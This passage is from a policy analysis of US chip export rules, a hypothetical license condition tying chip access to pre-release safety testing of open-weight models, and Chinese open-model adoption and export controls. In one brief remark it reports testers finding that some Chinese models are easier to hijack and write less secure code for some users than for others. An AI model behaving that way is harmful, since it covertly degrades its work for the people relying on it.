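The consequence in paragraph (4) is deliberately mild. Unauthorized distillation harms the copied company, which can sue, but it doesn't make a model dangerous. Anthropic argues, perhaps correctly, that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, but worst-case fine-tuning tests already measure what a model can do without safeguards. A finding of unauthorized distillation is a good reason to test the model's abilities, because a distilled model can fall below a computing threshold. If a finding blocked publication,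 closed-model companies could use complaints to keep cheap rivals off the market. A refusal unrelated to danger would also be harder to defend against free-speech objections to licensing.

The clause applies to the developer that collected the answers, not to people who later build on its model. Anysphere, the American company that makes the coding tool Cursor, based its Composer 2 model on a version of Moonshot's Kimi, according to the Hindustan Times. If Moonshot had distilled that version from Claude, a statistical test might well flag Composer 2 too, even though Anysphere had only downloaded a public file. Anysphere's training records would show where the resemblance came from.

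## What chip-access terms could require of model developers

Developers would accept safety tests and audits more readily if they got something they needed in return. Access to advanced chips is the obvious thing to offer, because training a strong model takes thousands of them, American companies design most of the best ones, and BIS already decides which foreign buyers may have them. Its terms became more detailed during 2026, and a few come close to regulating what a developer does with a finished model.

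### Selling H200s to China

Until January, BIS presumed that it would refuse any application to sell advanced AI chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200, AMD's MI325X and weaker chips. A chip qualifies if it has less than 21,000 in total processing performance (TPP), the measure of computing power in US export rules, and if it exchanges data with its memory at less than 6,500 gigabytes per second. The seller must certify that:

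- the sale won't delay American customers' orders or take factory capacity away from them;
- the computing power it sends to China and Macau is no more than half of what it has shipped to US customers in the same chip;
- an independent laboratory in the United States will test chips from every shipment, to confirm that they match the application;
- no military or intelligence user will receive the chips or use them remotely;
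- the buyer screens its own customers and guards its premises.

The seller also has to give BIS a list of the remote customers who will rent the chips, if they or their parent companies are in China, Macau, Russia, Iran or four other countries.

The volume cap is looser than it sounds because it is based on all the chips the seller has shipped to American customers since the product went on sale. If Nvidia had delivered a hypothetical one million H200s to American customers, it could apply to send 500,000 to China. The cap keeps growing until American buyers switch to newer chips.

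The conditions on the testing laboratory would suit a model evaluator fairly well. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, hold no stake in any party to the sale and earn nothing from the export beyond its fee. BIS can disqualify it at any time for any reason. But the laboratory's task is much simpler than an evaluator's, because it measures a chip's speed and compares the result with a number on a form, while nobody has agreed on a numerical limit for how dangerous a model may be.

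In a press release from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs the agency, justified the change by saying that selling the H200 to China under controlled conditions would strengthen the American technology industry. The agency therefore has a reason not to burden these sales with requirements that would drive buyers away.

### Inspections and investment

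In March, the press reported that Commerce was considering a much broader plan for buyers in other countries. According to Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules*, the plan would have sorted buyers by the number of Nvidia GB300 chips they wanted. Orders of up to 1,000 would get quick approval. Buyers who wanted more would need Commerce's permission to apply for a license, and would have to disclose their business activities and possibly admit American inspectors. A company that planned to run 200,000 or more in one country would have to invest in American AI infrastructure, and that country's government would have to give security assurances.

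Commerce confirmed only that officials were discussing how to formalize the approach of its Middle East agreements. Under recent licenses, the United Arab Emirates must invest a dollar in American AI infrastructure for every dollar it spends on its own. Tom's Hardware estimates that such terms would double the cost of the hardware, but this overstates the burden because the buyer would own a share of what it paid for in the United States. By November, BIS had chosen a single computing threshold for its new rule instead of size tiers.

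The UAE terms still matter as a precedent because they include an investment commitment, which has nothing to do with where chips end up. Most other conditions on chip licenses are meant to keep chips away from the wrong people. If Commerce can ask a buyer to spend money in the United States, it can probably also ask a buyer to test a model before publishing it. Inspectors would need to see a data center's job records as well as count its chips, because a chip count gives no information about the models being trained on them.

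### The November rule on rented computing

BIS's second chip rule of the year deals mainly with chips that never go to China. Since October 2023, BIS had barred sellers from sending advanced chips to other countries "for an entity" based in China, but the 2023 rule didn't expressly mention renting. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became top-ten importers of AI chips, partly because new data centers there sold computing time to Chinese companies that couldn't buy the chips themselves.

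The Bureau of Industry and Security's new rule took effect on November 19, 2026. According to *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), it is meant to prevent companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing restrictions. Its main provision, a new section 744.24 of the Export Administration Regulations, requires a seller to get a license if it knows that advanced chips are going to a foreign data center that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP (total processing performance) of computing power to or for companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The requirement also covers data centers serving companies whose parents are based in those places.

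An example shows how the duties pass from one company to the next:

1. A server maker wants to sell Nvidia machines to a data center in Norway. It asks for the data center's customer checks, including whether anyone in China owns or controls a customer.
2. If the data center refuses to answer, the law presumes that the server maker knows about a prohibited use, and it can't safely proceed until it has resolved the doubt.
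3. The answers are clean, so the sale needs no license. The server maker must still notify the data center that it will need one if the use of the chips changes.
4. A year later the data center rents 1,000 of its H100 chips to a Swiss start-up, which uses them to train a model for a company in Shanghai. The data center now needs a license, even though it has no Chinese customer and hasn't moved a single chip.

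Step 4 rests on BIS's explanation that the control covers indirect access. According to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026), the license requirement applies even if the data center's customer is from an unrestricted country, when that customer is training models for a restricted company, helping to train them, or providing models to it. BIS also counts "linked data centers" as one data center. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that these are facilities networked to share work as a unified whole, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by dividing one cluster between two buildings.

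A data center that already provides this much computing to restricted companies has 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions". WilmerHale notes that the rule doesn't identify which existing prohibition such a data center would violate by continuing without one. The only exemption is for commercial recommender systems, such as software that suggests products in an online shop, and anyone who uses the exemption must report the arrangement to BIS.

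The rule also requires a license to send advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, whatever the buyer plans to do with them, because BIS sees a high risk that the chips will be diverted. Buyers with American headquarters or parents are excluded if the seller files monthly reports. BIS is taking comments until January 18, 2027. (That is a federal holiday, which may be why Morrison Foerster gives January 19.)

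### How much computing 12,000,000 TPP is

TPP is the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An Nvidia H100 can do about 989.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and 989.5 × 16 = 15,832. The threshold is therefore

*12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100 chips*

The H200 has the same TPP. The threshold comes to 334 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips, or five of its 72-chip racks. The threshold is less than half of what the rescinded AI Diffusion Rule of 2025 would have let each customer buy in a year without a license.

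A developer with 758 H100s could train some serious open-weight models if it were willing to wait. With 16-bit numbers, 12,000,000 TPP is 7.5 × 10^17 operations per second. Chips rarely reach their peak speed in training, so this estimate assumes 40 percent of that, or 3 × 10^17. At that speed, a model with 70 billion weights that needs 6 × 10^24 operations would take about 230 days to train, and one with 400 billion weights that needs 3.6 × 10^25 would take nearly four years. Using 8-bit numbers could roughly halve these times, but a developer competing at the frontier would still need far more chips. Transformer reported in January 2025 that developers had trained the leading models of that time on the equivalent of about 20,000 H100s, some 26 times the threshold.

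The 12,000,000 TPP threshold is a poor guide to the danger of an adapted model. *Deep Ignorance* reports attacks on filtered models that needed two chips for 17 hours. A lab that retrains a strong open model to write computer attacks, or distills a good closed one, would use a small fraction of that amount. A duty to test before release that applied only above the threshold would cover companies that train large models from scratch but miss most of the people who modify them.

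The threshold also applies per data center rather than per developer. A Chinese lab could rent 700 H100s in each of three unconnected data centers without putting any of them over the threshold, as long as none had other restricted customers. It couldn't easily spread one training run across them, because the chips would need to exchange data constantly and the data centers would then no longer be unconnected. But it could use one to write training examples, another to train the model and a third to test it.

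### Whether any term already covers model release

Under the January rule, if the Chinese buyer rents out computing power, the seller must verify that the buyer and its renters "will not transfer model weights trained on the AI commodities" to any user not disclosed in the license application, unless BIS authorizes it. A law-firm analysis on Mondaq (2026) also interprets this as a ban on undisclosed transfers of weights.

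Read literally, the term could stop an open-weight release. Suppose a lab in Hangzhou rents H200s from a Chinese cloud company, trains a model on them and posts the weights on Hugging Face. The license application can't have listed everyone who downloads the weights. The EAR's exclusion for published material wouldn't settle whether the release is allowed, because the restriction comes from a promise attached to the chips, which are themselves subject to the EAR.

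The lab could fairly reply that an "end user" in export law usually means the person who uses the exported goods, and someone with a copy of the model never uses the H200. BIS probably wasn't thinking of open releases. The neighboring terms concern military and intelligence users, so this one was probably meant to keep weights from reaching them through a cloud company. The term also doesn't apply to a lab that buys H200s only for its own use.

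The November rule is similarly unclear about open models. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) says that a license is necessary when remote access "is being used to train or supply models" for restricted companies. A French developer that trains an open model in a rented data center abroad and publishes it has, in a sense, supplied it to every company in China that can download it. It would be a stretch to call publication providing a model to a particular company, and BIS gives no sign of intending that reading. But a cautious data center operator might still ask customers about their publication plans, because the operator would need the license.

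Neither term requires anyone to test a model before publishing it. BIS could write one that does, and section 744.24 is a better template than the January rule because it controls how chips are used, while a condition in a sales license mostly binds the buyer at the time of sale. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that chips already installed in a foreign data center can need a new authorization if their use changes. BIS could also control the use of chips to train a powerful model whose developer intends to publish the weights without testing the model.

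Proving a violation would be difficult because weights carry no record of the chips that produced them. A developer could train a model partly on American chips in Malaysia and partly on Huawei chips at home, and claim that the Malaysian share was small. The data center's billing records would show how much computing the developer bought but not what it did with it. BIS would also be stretching its authority further than it already has, by using control over computing to regulate publication. WilmerHale doubts that the export statute clearly lets BIS regulate remote computing at all.

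### Chips bought at home

When Nvidia sells chips to Meta for a data center in Texas, it is not exporting them, so BIS has no license to attach conditions to. The November rule covers exports, reexports and in-country transfers, and the EAR define in-country transfers as changes within a foreign country. According to National Law Review, the rule also doesn't apply to computing that a Chinese company rents from a data center inside the United States. Export terms therefore give the government much more influence over a lab in Paris or Singapore than over an American lab that builds in the United States.

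Chip-access terms give BIS some leverage over American developers that build data centers abroad. The November rule makes no exception for foreign data centers that American companies run. The exclusion for the five added countries lets companies such as Microsoft equip a Malaysian data center without a license, and BIS could make that exclusion conditional on the company submitting its open-weight models for testing. A company with billions of dollars of construction under way in Malaysia might well agree, but one that had yet to choose a site could avoid the condition by building in the United States.

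Attaching conditions to tariff exemptions would give the government no leverage over developers that buy only newer chips, as most frontier developers do. In January, Trump put a 25 percent tariff on certain advanced chips and exempted those for US data centers, start-ups, research and several other domestic uses. In principle, he could limit the exemption to companies that test their models before release. But according to Mondaq, the tariff covers only chips with a total processing performance (TPP) between 14,000 and 17,500 or between 20,800 and 21,100. Those ranges include the H200, at 15,832, and the MI325X, at 20,919, but not the newer B200, at 36,000.

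Congress could require chip sellers to impose terms on domestic customers, but conditions on new sales wouldn't affect the large numbers of chips that big developers already own. Courts also restrict the government's power to make people give up a constitutional right in return for a benefit, so a developer could raise much the same free-speech objection as it would to a release license. If Congress has to pass a law anyway, regulating the release itself would be simpler.

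### Whether BIS can enforce its terms

A condition on chip sales works only if somebody buys the chips. On the day BIS announced the January rule, Roy (2026) reported for Bloomberg, in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*, that David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said China was "rejecting" the H200. A company that turns down the chips owes BIS no laboratory tests, customer list or promise about weights. China's government can also turn buyers away from a deal whose terms it dislikes, and it would surely dislike a duty to show unpublished models to an American agency.

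Chips that reach Chinese users by other routes come with no terms either. The smuggling network that Gomes cites moved at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in about seven months. For the 2026 fiscal year, Congress set aside at least $10 million for BIS to enforce its limits on who may use these chips and for what. That is small compared with the value of the smuggled chips, though the comparison is crude because one good investigation can stop a lot of smuggling.

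BIS has also been inconsistent about rented computing:

- For years it told cloud companies that renting out computing fell outside the EAR.
- In May 2025 it called training AI models for Chinese companies a red flag for possible military or weapons uses, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025). That was a warning, not a general ban on renting.
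- In June 2026 it confirmed that chip licenses follow Chinese-headquartered buyers wherever they are in the world, but told legitimate data centers that they didn't have to stop using chips they already had, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports.
- In November it took the position that sellers had needed a license since 2023 if a Chinese company was to use more than half of a data center's computing power, and it invited violators to turn themselves in.

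Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past data center deals "contestable", which seems generous to BIS. A Malaysian operator that read the official advice in 2024 could reasonably have thought it was acting lawfully, so the November rule isn't evidence that operators were ignoring clear terms. Large amounts of computing power did go to Chinese companies for three years while officials disagreed about whether the law allowed it. They may still disagree, because BIS's announcement says that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule.

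BIS now threatens harsher penalties, which Legal 500 lists as import restrictions and a lower export-control status for countries that tolerate evasion, and blacklisting for the companies involved. Enforcement still depends on what sellers and data centers report about their own customers, and both earn more if those reports are reassuring. BIS's paperwork estimate for the January rule was 100 more applications a year and 28.3 more hours of work, or 17 minutes per application, which doesn't suggest close scrutiny.

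### A draft license condition

The following condition is invented for illustration. BIS could attach it to licenses for chips going to large foreign data centers. Its notice system comes from section 744.24.

1. **Scope.** The condition applies to a license for advanced chips going to a data center outside the United States that has more than 12,000,000 TPP, counting linked data centers together.
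2. **Notice.** The seller must give these terms to the data center in writing, and the data center must give them to every customer that rents more than 12,000,000 TPP.
3. **Records.** The data center must record how many chips each such customer uses and for how long, and keep the records for five years. It must tell BIS when a customer has rented enough computing to perform 10^25 operations within a year.
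4. **Testing.** A customer that reaches that level and plans to publish the weights of a model trained there must first give CAISI the weights and the results of a worst-case fine-tuning test. It may publish after 30 days unless CAISI finds that the model fails the standard that applies to American developers.
5. **Consequence.** If the customer publishes without the test, or after a failed one, BIS will presume denial of licenses for chips intended for that customer for two years, and the data center must stop serving it. BIS will not penalize a data center that gave the notice and kept accurate records.
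6. **Equal treatment.** Paragraphs (4) and (5) apply only while American developers have the same duty to test.

A data center already keeps most of the records in paragraph (3) to bill its customers. Suppose a Malaysian operator has 2,000 B200 chips, or 72,000,000 TPP, and rents all of them to one lab. At their peak speed on 16-bit numbers, the chips could perform 10^25 operations in about 26 days. At 40 percent of that speed, they would need about nine weeks. The operator would have to report the lab after 26 days, because it can measure how many hours the lab uses the chips but not how efficiently it uses them.

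Many of those reports would be false alarms. A company that rents the same 2,000 chips to answer customers' questions would also pass the limit in 26 days without training anything. It would have to declare to BIS that it had not trained a model, and BIS would have to decide whether to believe it. The data center could help by noting whether the chips were exchanging data in the heavy, regular pattern of a large training run, though a developer could disguise a run if it was willing to train more slowly.

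Without paragraph (6), a French lab that rented chips in Malaysia would need a safety test to publish a model that Meta could publish from Texas without one. Other governments would see this as protection for American companies, and they would be partly right. Paragraph (6) would also delay the testing duty until Congress had dealt with domestic releases. Until then, BIS would receive only the reports in paragraph (3).

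## Whether US conditions would reach foreign models

A US release license would bind companies that American officials can fine, but most of the best open-weight models come from companies they can't fine. According to the Atlantic Council's *The best AI you can own is Chinese*, Chinese labs have released the strongest open models since 2025, and in mid-July Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked fourth among all models, open or closed, on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. A license would apply in full to Meta, Nvidia and Reflection AI, which publish American alternatives, but hardly at all to Moonshot.

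### How widely people use Chinese models

The most quoted figures are shares of the tokens that pass through the routing service OpenRouter. Chinese open models rose from almost none of that traffic in late 2024 to nearly 30 percent, according to Townhall's *America Won't Win the AI Race by Closing Itself Off* (2026). By the middle of this year Chinese models had about 61 percent, the National Law Review reports, and in October the three most popular models on the service were Chinese.

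War on the Rocks (2026) describes nearly the same rise, from 1 percent to 30 percent by the end of 2025, as a share of "global AI workloads". That is probably OpenRouter's figure with too broad a label, since most AI use doesn't go through OpenRouter. Its records exclude people who use ChatGPT directly, companies that buy directly from Anthropic or Google, and companies that run a model on their own machines.

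Counting tokens also overstates the commercial share of cheap models. Townhall cites Georgia Tech research estimating that open models cost about $0.23 per million tokens to run, against $1.86 for closed ones. If every Chinese model on OpenRouter were priced at the lower figure and every other model at the higher one, the Chinese models' 61 percent of tokens would bring in about 16 percent of the revenue.

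Alibaba's Qwen family had passed 700 million downloads by April and one billion by July. Using Hugging Face's data, Kaffee and Longpre (2025) found in *Policymakers Overlook How Open Source AI Is Reshaping Global Power* that American companies' models accounted for well over half of open-weight downloads in the early 2020s. That share has since fallen. Downloads are an imperfect measure of use, because a company that downloads a model again for every new server can add thousands to the count, while someone who downloads it once and uses it daily for a year adds one.

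Derivative models, the modified versions that other people publish, show which models developers choose to build on. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises Congress on China, put the number of Qwen derivatives at more than 100,000 in March, and the Manhattan Institute's October figure was about 50 percent higher. Qwen is the base for roughly 40 percent of new derivatives on Hugging Face. Many derivatives are compressed copies or abandoned experiments, so the count is a poor measure of how many products depend on them.

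Together, the figures are good evidence that Chinese models lead among developers who want open weights. They don't show that Chinese models lead in AI use generally, and none of them measures criminal use, which a safety license would be meant to prevent.

### Who is within reach

| Actor | What US law could do | What would escape it |
|---|---|---|
| US developer | Require a license before release | Little, unless a foreign affiliate trains and publishes the model |
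| US host, such as Hugging Face, Amazon or Together AI | Forbid it to store or serve an unlicensed model | Hosts abroad, such as Alibaba's ModelScope |
| US business that uses AI | Require disclosure, or prohibit some uses | Internal tools that nobody reports |
| Federal agency | Bar a model by order or through procurement rules | Contractors' software that the rules don't mention |
| Foreign developer posting files abroad | Threaten its access to chips and American suppliers | The release itself |
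| Private user with a copy | Prosecute harmful conduct | Possession and private use |

Congress could bar the hosts from serving any model above the danger level, foreign or American, until it had passed the same test. This wouldn't need Beijing's cooperation, because CAISI can download public weights and test them itself, as it did with Z.ai's GLM-5.2.

The test would come too late to work as a release license, though, because the weights would already be public. Moonshot uploaded K3's weights on July 27. Under a 30-day test, American hosts would have had to wait until August 26 to serve the model, while anyone else could have downloaded it from a foreign site on the first day. The rule would protect American developers from unequal treatment, but it would delay law-abiding customers much more than attackers.

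Hosts matter most for the largest models. K3 has 2.8 trillion weights and fills about 1.4 terabytes even at half a byte per weight, so most people who want to use it have to rent a server or pay someone who runs one. People can increasingly run smaller models without a host. The Atlantic Council article describes laptops due this fall that can run models of roughly 120 billion weights locally.

### Limits on use in the United States

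The government can refuse to use a product without regulating anyone else. In early 2025, the Commerce Department and NASA were among the agencies that barred employees from using DeepSeek on government devices. The main worry was that DeepSeek's app sent users' data to China.

A ban on one company's app does not cover other companies' models. For example, a rule naming only DeepSeek would not have prohibited the Alibaba model that Reuters found on a federal website for searching proposed regulations. The worry about data also does not apply to weights on an American server, which send nothing to China unless someone connects them to a system that sends data there.

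The model's behavior remains a concern. According to the Manhattan Institute, independent testers found that Chinese models are easier to hijack than American ones and that several write less secure code for some users than for others. Anyone who downloads the weights gets these faults too, so an agency that cares about them needs to test each model it installs, whoever made it.

Reuters reported on November 18, in an article carried by the Hindustan Times, that the Treasury and the White House science office had discussed requiring American companies to disclose on their websites any use of Chinese models. The report cited three people and said it was unclear whether the plan was gaining support or would become a formal rule.

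The plan would apply to companies such as Airbnb, whose customer service agent uses Qwen. Airbnb told Reuters that it runs "overwhelmingly on U.S.-origin models" and uses a few open Chinese ones only through approved American providers, which keep its data separate. A statement that a company "uses Chinese AI" would embarrass Airbnb as much as a company that sends its customers' messages to a server in Hangzhou, so a useful disclosure rule would let readers distinguish between them.

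Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House select committee on China, welcomed the idea and said that risks remain even when American companies run the models themselves. He and Andrew Garbarino, chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee, opened an investigation this year into American companies' use of Chinese AI. They wrote to Airbnb, to DoorDash, which routes some internal tasks through Kimi, and to Anysphere, which based Composer 2 on Kimi. The inquiry can produce embarrassing documents and perhaps lead to a bill, but it can't ban anything itself. Like the disclosure plan, it concerns dependence on China more than dangerous capabilities, and neither would stop the release of a model.

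### What a ban would take

In 2025, Senator Josh Hawley proposed a much stronger measure. According to Just Security, his bill would have banned imports of all AI models from China and exports of models to it, including open ones. *Where the Weight Lies*, a Lawfare article by Meyers, Tridgell and Sharma (2026), examines what a ban on open-weight models would look like, whether anyone could implement it, and how it would affect digital sovereignty (roughly, a country's control over the technology it relies on).

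The Atlantic Council's essay against a ban raises three cases that show how hard the drafting would be:

- **An American company runs a Chinese model on its own servers.** Stopping hosts from supplying the model wouldn't affect copies already inside the company, so the law would have to prohibit use, and officials would need some way to find it.
- **An American start-up improves a Chinese model.** If the ban followed a model's ancestry, it would cover Composer 2, and also K2 Think from the United Arab Emirates and a recent version of Singapore's SEA-LION, both built on Qwen. If it followed the publisher's nationality, anyone could fine-tune Qwen for an afternoon and publish it from Delaware.
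- **A derivative ends up on a server in Europe.** Americans could reach it through a browser, so the government would have to block foreign websites or punish the people who visit them.

Commerce has banned foreign software before. In 2024 it prohibited the Russian company Kaspersky from selling its antivirus products in the United States, though it did not penalize people who kept using them. Cutting off the supplier was nearly enough because antivirus software soon becomes useless without updates, but model weights keep working without the supplier.

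A ban could still reduce commercial dependence on China, which might satisfy its supporters, but it would hurt American start-ups. Nearly half the founders who responded to a Y Combinator survey said open-weight models powered their products. However, the survey covered only founders in the firm's network and included open models from any country, not just China.

### China's draft controls

The Chinese government may restrict some of these models itself. On October 16, 2026, its commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's catalogue of export restrictions. Companies would be banned from exporting 14 of them and would need a license to export the other 26. The banned group includes tools that write malicious code able to attack critical infrastructure, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026).

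Large models fall mostly in the licensed group. The draft covers a model's core technology, including its weights, source code and architecture, if the model meets any one of three conditions:

- Its developer used at least 10^26 computing operations to train it.
- It has at least two trillion weights.
- It ranks in the world's top ten at the time of export.

The computing threshold is 10^26 operations, the same as California's, and no Chinese model appears to have reached it so far. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology, cites estimates from the research group Epoch AI that the largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold.

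The size threshold does catch Chinese models, because labs there build large models with a design called mixture of experts. It saves computing by using only a small part of a model's weights for each token. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B has 2.4 trillion weights, and its name implies that about 95 billion are active at a time. At six operations per active weight per token, its training would reach 10^26 operations only after about 175 trillion tokens, compared with about 7 trillion for a model of the same size that used all its weights every time. ChinaTalk lists four Chinese models above two trillion weights, including K3. Developers could avoid this threshold by building slightly smaller models, as DeepSeek and Z.ai have so far done for their own reasons.

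The ranking condition is the vaguest. The draft refers to mainstream testing organizations without naming any, and a model could make the top ten for overall performance, a special skill, safety, training efficiency or worldwide usage. A cheap model of middling ability could therefore need a license because many people use it. The three Chinese models that led OpenRouter in October might need one for that reason alone.

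None of the three conditions concerns whether a model can help someone build a weapon. Other entries in the draft cover hacking tools and models trained on sensitive Chinese data, but the general test for large models is based on size and rank. ChinaTalk classes it among the controls aimed mainly at protecting intellectual property. A model could easily pass an American safety test and be refused a Chinese export license, or the reverse.

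### Whether free publication counts as an export

The draft controls exclude AI technology already in the public domain through open release or academic papers, so they would not cover K3 or any other model whose weights people can already download. A first upload is harder to classify, because the weights aren't public until it happens. The American exclusion for published material has the same problem.

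The ministry seems to treat the upload as an export that gets easy approval. Its statement offers "automatic authorization" for open releases, and Global Times' *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026) describes the process as "immediate approval upon filing". On paper this resembles the American email rule for encryption code. But officials learn from a filing which model is coming, and they can later make approval harder to get. Shivam, in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, cites Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, who said it was unclear what the expedited process would mean in practice.

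Colville also thought the new paperwork could delay or prevent deals to put the most capable Chinese models on global cloud services. The controls don't cover using a restricted model through an API or an app, but they do cover deploying it on foreign infrastructure. This shouldn't matter for a fully public model, since anyone can install it, but it could matter a great deal to a cloud company that wants the weights on launch day, before the public has them.

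One part of the announcement has been in force since October 16. Companies must register with the Ministry of Commerce before exporting any listed technology, and the rule also covers exports that were under way on that date. Registration applies when a company transfers ownership abroad, licenses Chinese technology for use abroad, or comes under foreign control, and the ministry can add other cases.

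The Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026) cites licensing model weights as an example of the second case. Publishing weights under a permissive license largely fits that description, since the license authorizes anyone in the world to use them. The registration form also has a space for explaining exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open releases. Akin considers the scope of the duty unsettled. A cautious lab would register before uploading a listed model, and the ministry would learn the number of such releases.

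The consultation closed on November 15, and no final catalogue appears to have followed by early December. Yulchon's *China Moves To Expand Export Controls* (2026), posted on December 1, leaves the final scope to be determined. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), posted two days later, still calls the changes a proposal, though both firms may have written their notices before posting them. ChinaTalk points out that labs have a reason to release any model that would cross the thresholds before the rule takes effect, because weights published by then stay exempt.

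### What would confirm the displacement argument

Opponents of licensing predict that it would send users to Chinese models without reducing the danger. After Commerce froze Anthropic's models in June, former US official Saif Khan expected much of the world to prefer Chinese open models to American frontier ones, "at least on the margin" (Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026)).

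The adoption figures are weaker evidence for this argument than they seem. Chinese models gained their share while the United States had no release license, so licensing can't have caused the rise. Price and a steady supply of good models are more likely causes. The figures do show that developers switch readily, and the argument depends on that. But they also suggest that many people who want open weights have already switched, so there are fewer left for an American license to drive away.

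The June shutdown is the closest thing to an experiment. If the argument is right, Chinese models' share of traffic should have jumped after June 12 and kept some of the gain when Fable 5 returned on July 1. The comparison would have to account for the releases of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in mid-June and K3 on July 16, which would have drawn users anyway. It would also measure only how users respond to losing closed models. People who lose a promised open model might be more likely to switch to another open one, because they wanted to run it themselves.

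A better test would be to track the users of an American open-weight family after the government delayed or refused its next version. They could move to Qwen, keep using the old version, or pay for a closed American model. If most moved to Qwen, the commercial half of the argument would be right, but if most kept the old version, licensing would hurt American developers less than they fear.

The safety benefit of refusing a model depends on whether its foreign substitute is equally dangerous. The Georgia Tech research found that open models reach about 90 percent of closed models' performance on release and close the rest of the gap in about 13 weeks, down from 27 a year earlier. CAISI's estimates of the lag for Chinese models range from four to eight months. Refusing to let an American lab publish a model as strong as the best closed ones might therefore keep that ability out of public hands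 for three to eight months, and defenders could use that time to repair software.

The commercial harm could outlast a short delay. Luong describes a loop in which wide use of Chinese models leads to more improvements, which bring more use. If that is right, developers who leave an American model family for a few months may not return. An August 2026 article in Just Security, which argues for limits on Chinese models, says their spread is already displacing America's open-source developers. Daniels and Dohmen (2026), in *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition*, recommend stronger support for American open models and incentives for permissive user terms. Such support could accompany a license limited to the most dangerous models, since most of the benefit would go to the rest.

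### If both countries restrict releases

US conditions can push users to Chinese models only if those models are available abroad, and Beijing may not always allow that. *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (The Wire China, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in early July to discuss curbs on overseas access to their best models. The options went as far as barring public release. Days later Xi Jinping urged the world to embrace open source and, in the same speech, called for laws and monitoring to keep AI secure.

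Beijing has good reasons to keep allowing open-weight releases. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* describes them as a hedge against American limits on computing. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, says they also win Chinese companies attention, talent and goodwill. He doubts that fear of dissidents would end the policy, because the state already watches its own internet closely, but he thinks a growing cyber threat to Chinese interests could. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, concludes that Beijing is still allowing open releases while making clear that it can stop them.

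If China also restricted its open models, no third country could quickly replace them. The National Law Review article puts the American and Chinese share of frontier computing power at about 90 percent, and France's Mistral makes strong open models that fall short of the frontier. A US license would then keep a dangerous new model off the market for much longer than it could now. For the most capable models, this would answer most of the objection that licensing only shifts users to foreign alternatives.

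If both the United States and China restricted open weights, much of the burden would fall on other governments. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) keeps an index of national AI projects. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, a post in the Consensus Drift newsletter by a co-author of the index, reports that 40 of the 50 language-model projects disclose how they were made, and that 23 of those 40 build at least partly on someone else's open weights. Vivek Chilukuri's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, published by CNAS, treats the October draft as a possible turn away from China's long support for open models and considers what it would mean for such countries. Under both sets of restrictions, they would have to train models from scratch, rent closed ones, or keep adapting old ones.

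US and Chinese controls together would still miss some dangerous models. China's thresholds would let through a small model specialized in virology, and a US license would not apply to a Chinese lab that published one. The Wire China article warns that an open model that clears "a badly drawn line" spreads worldwide, so people everywhere would depend on the weaker of the two reviews.
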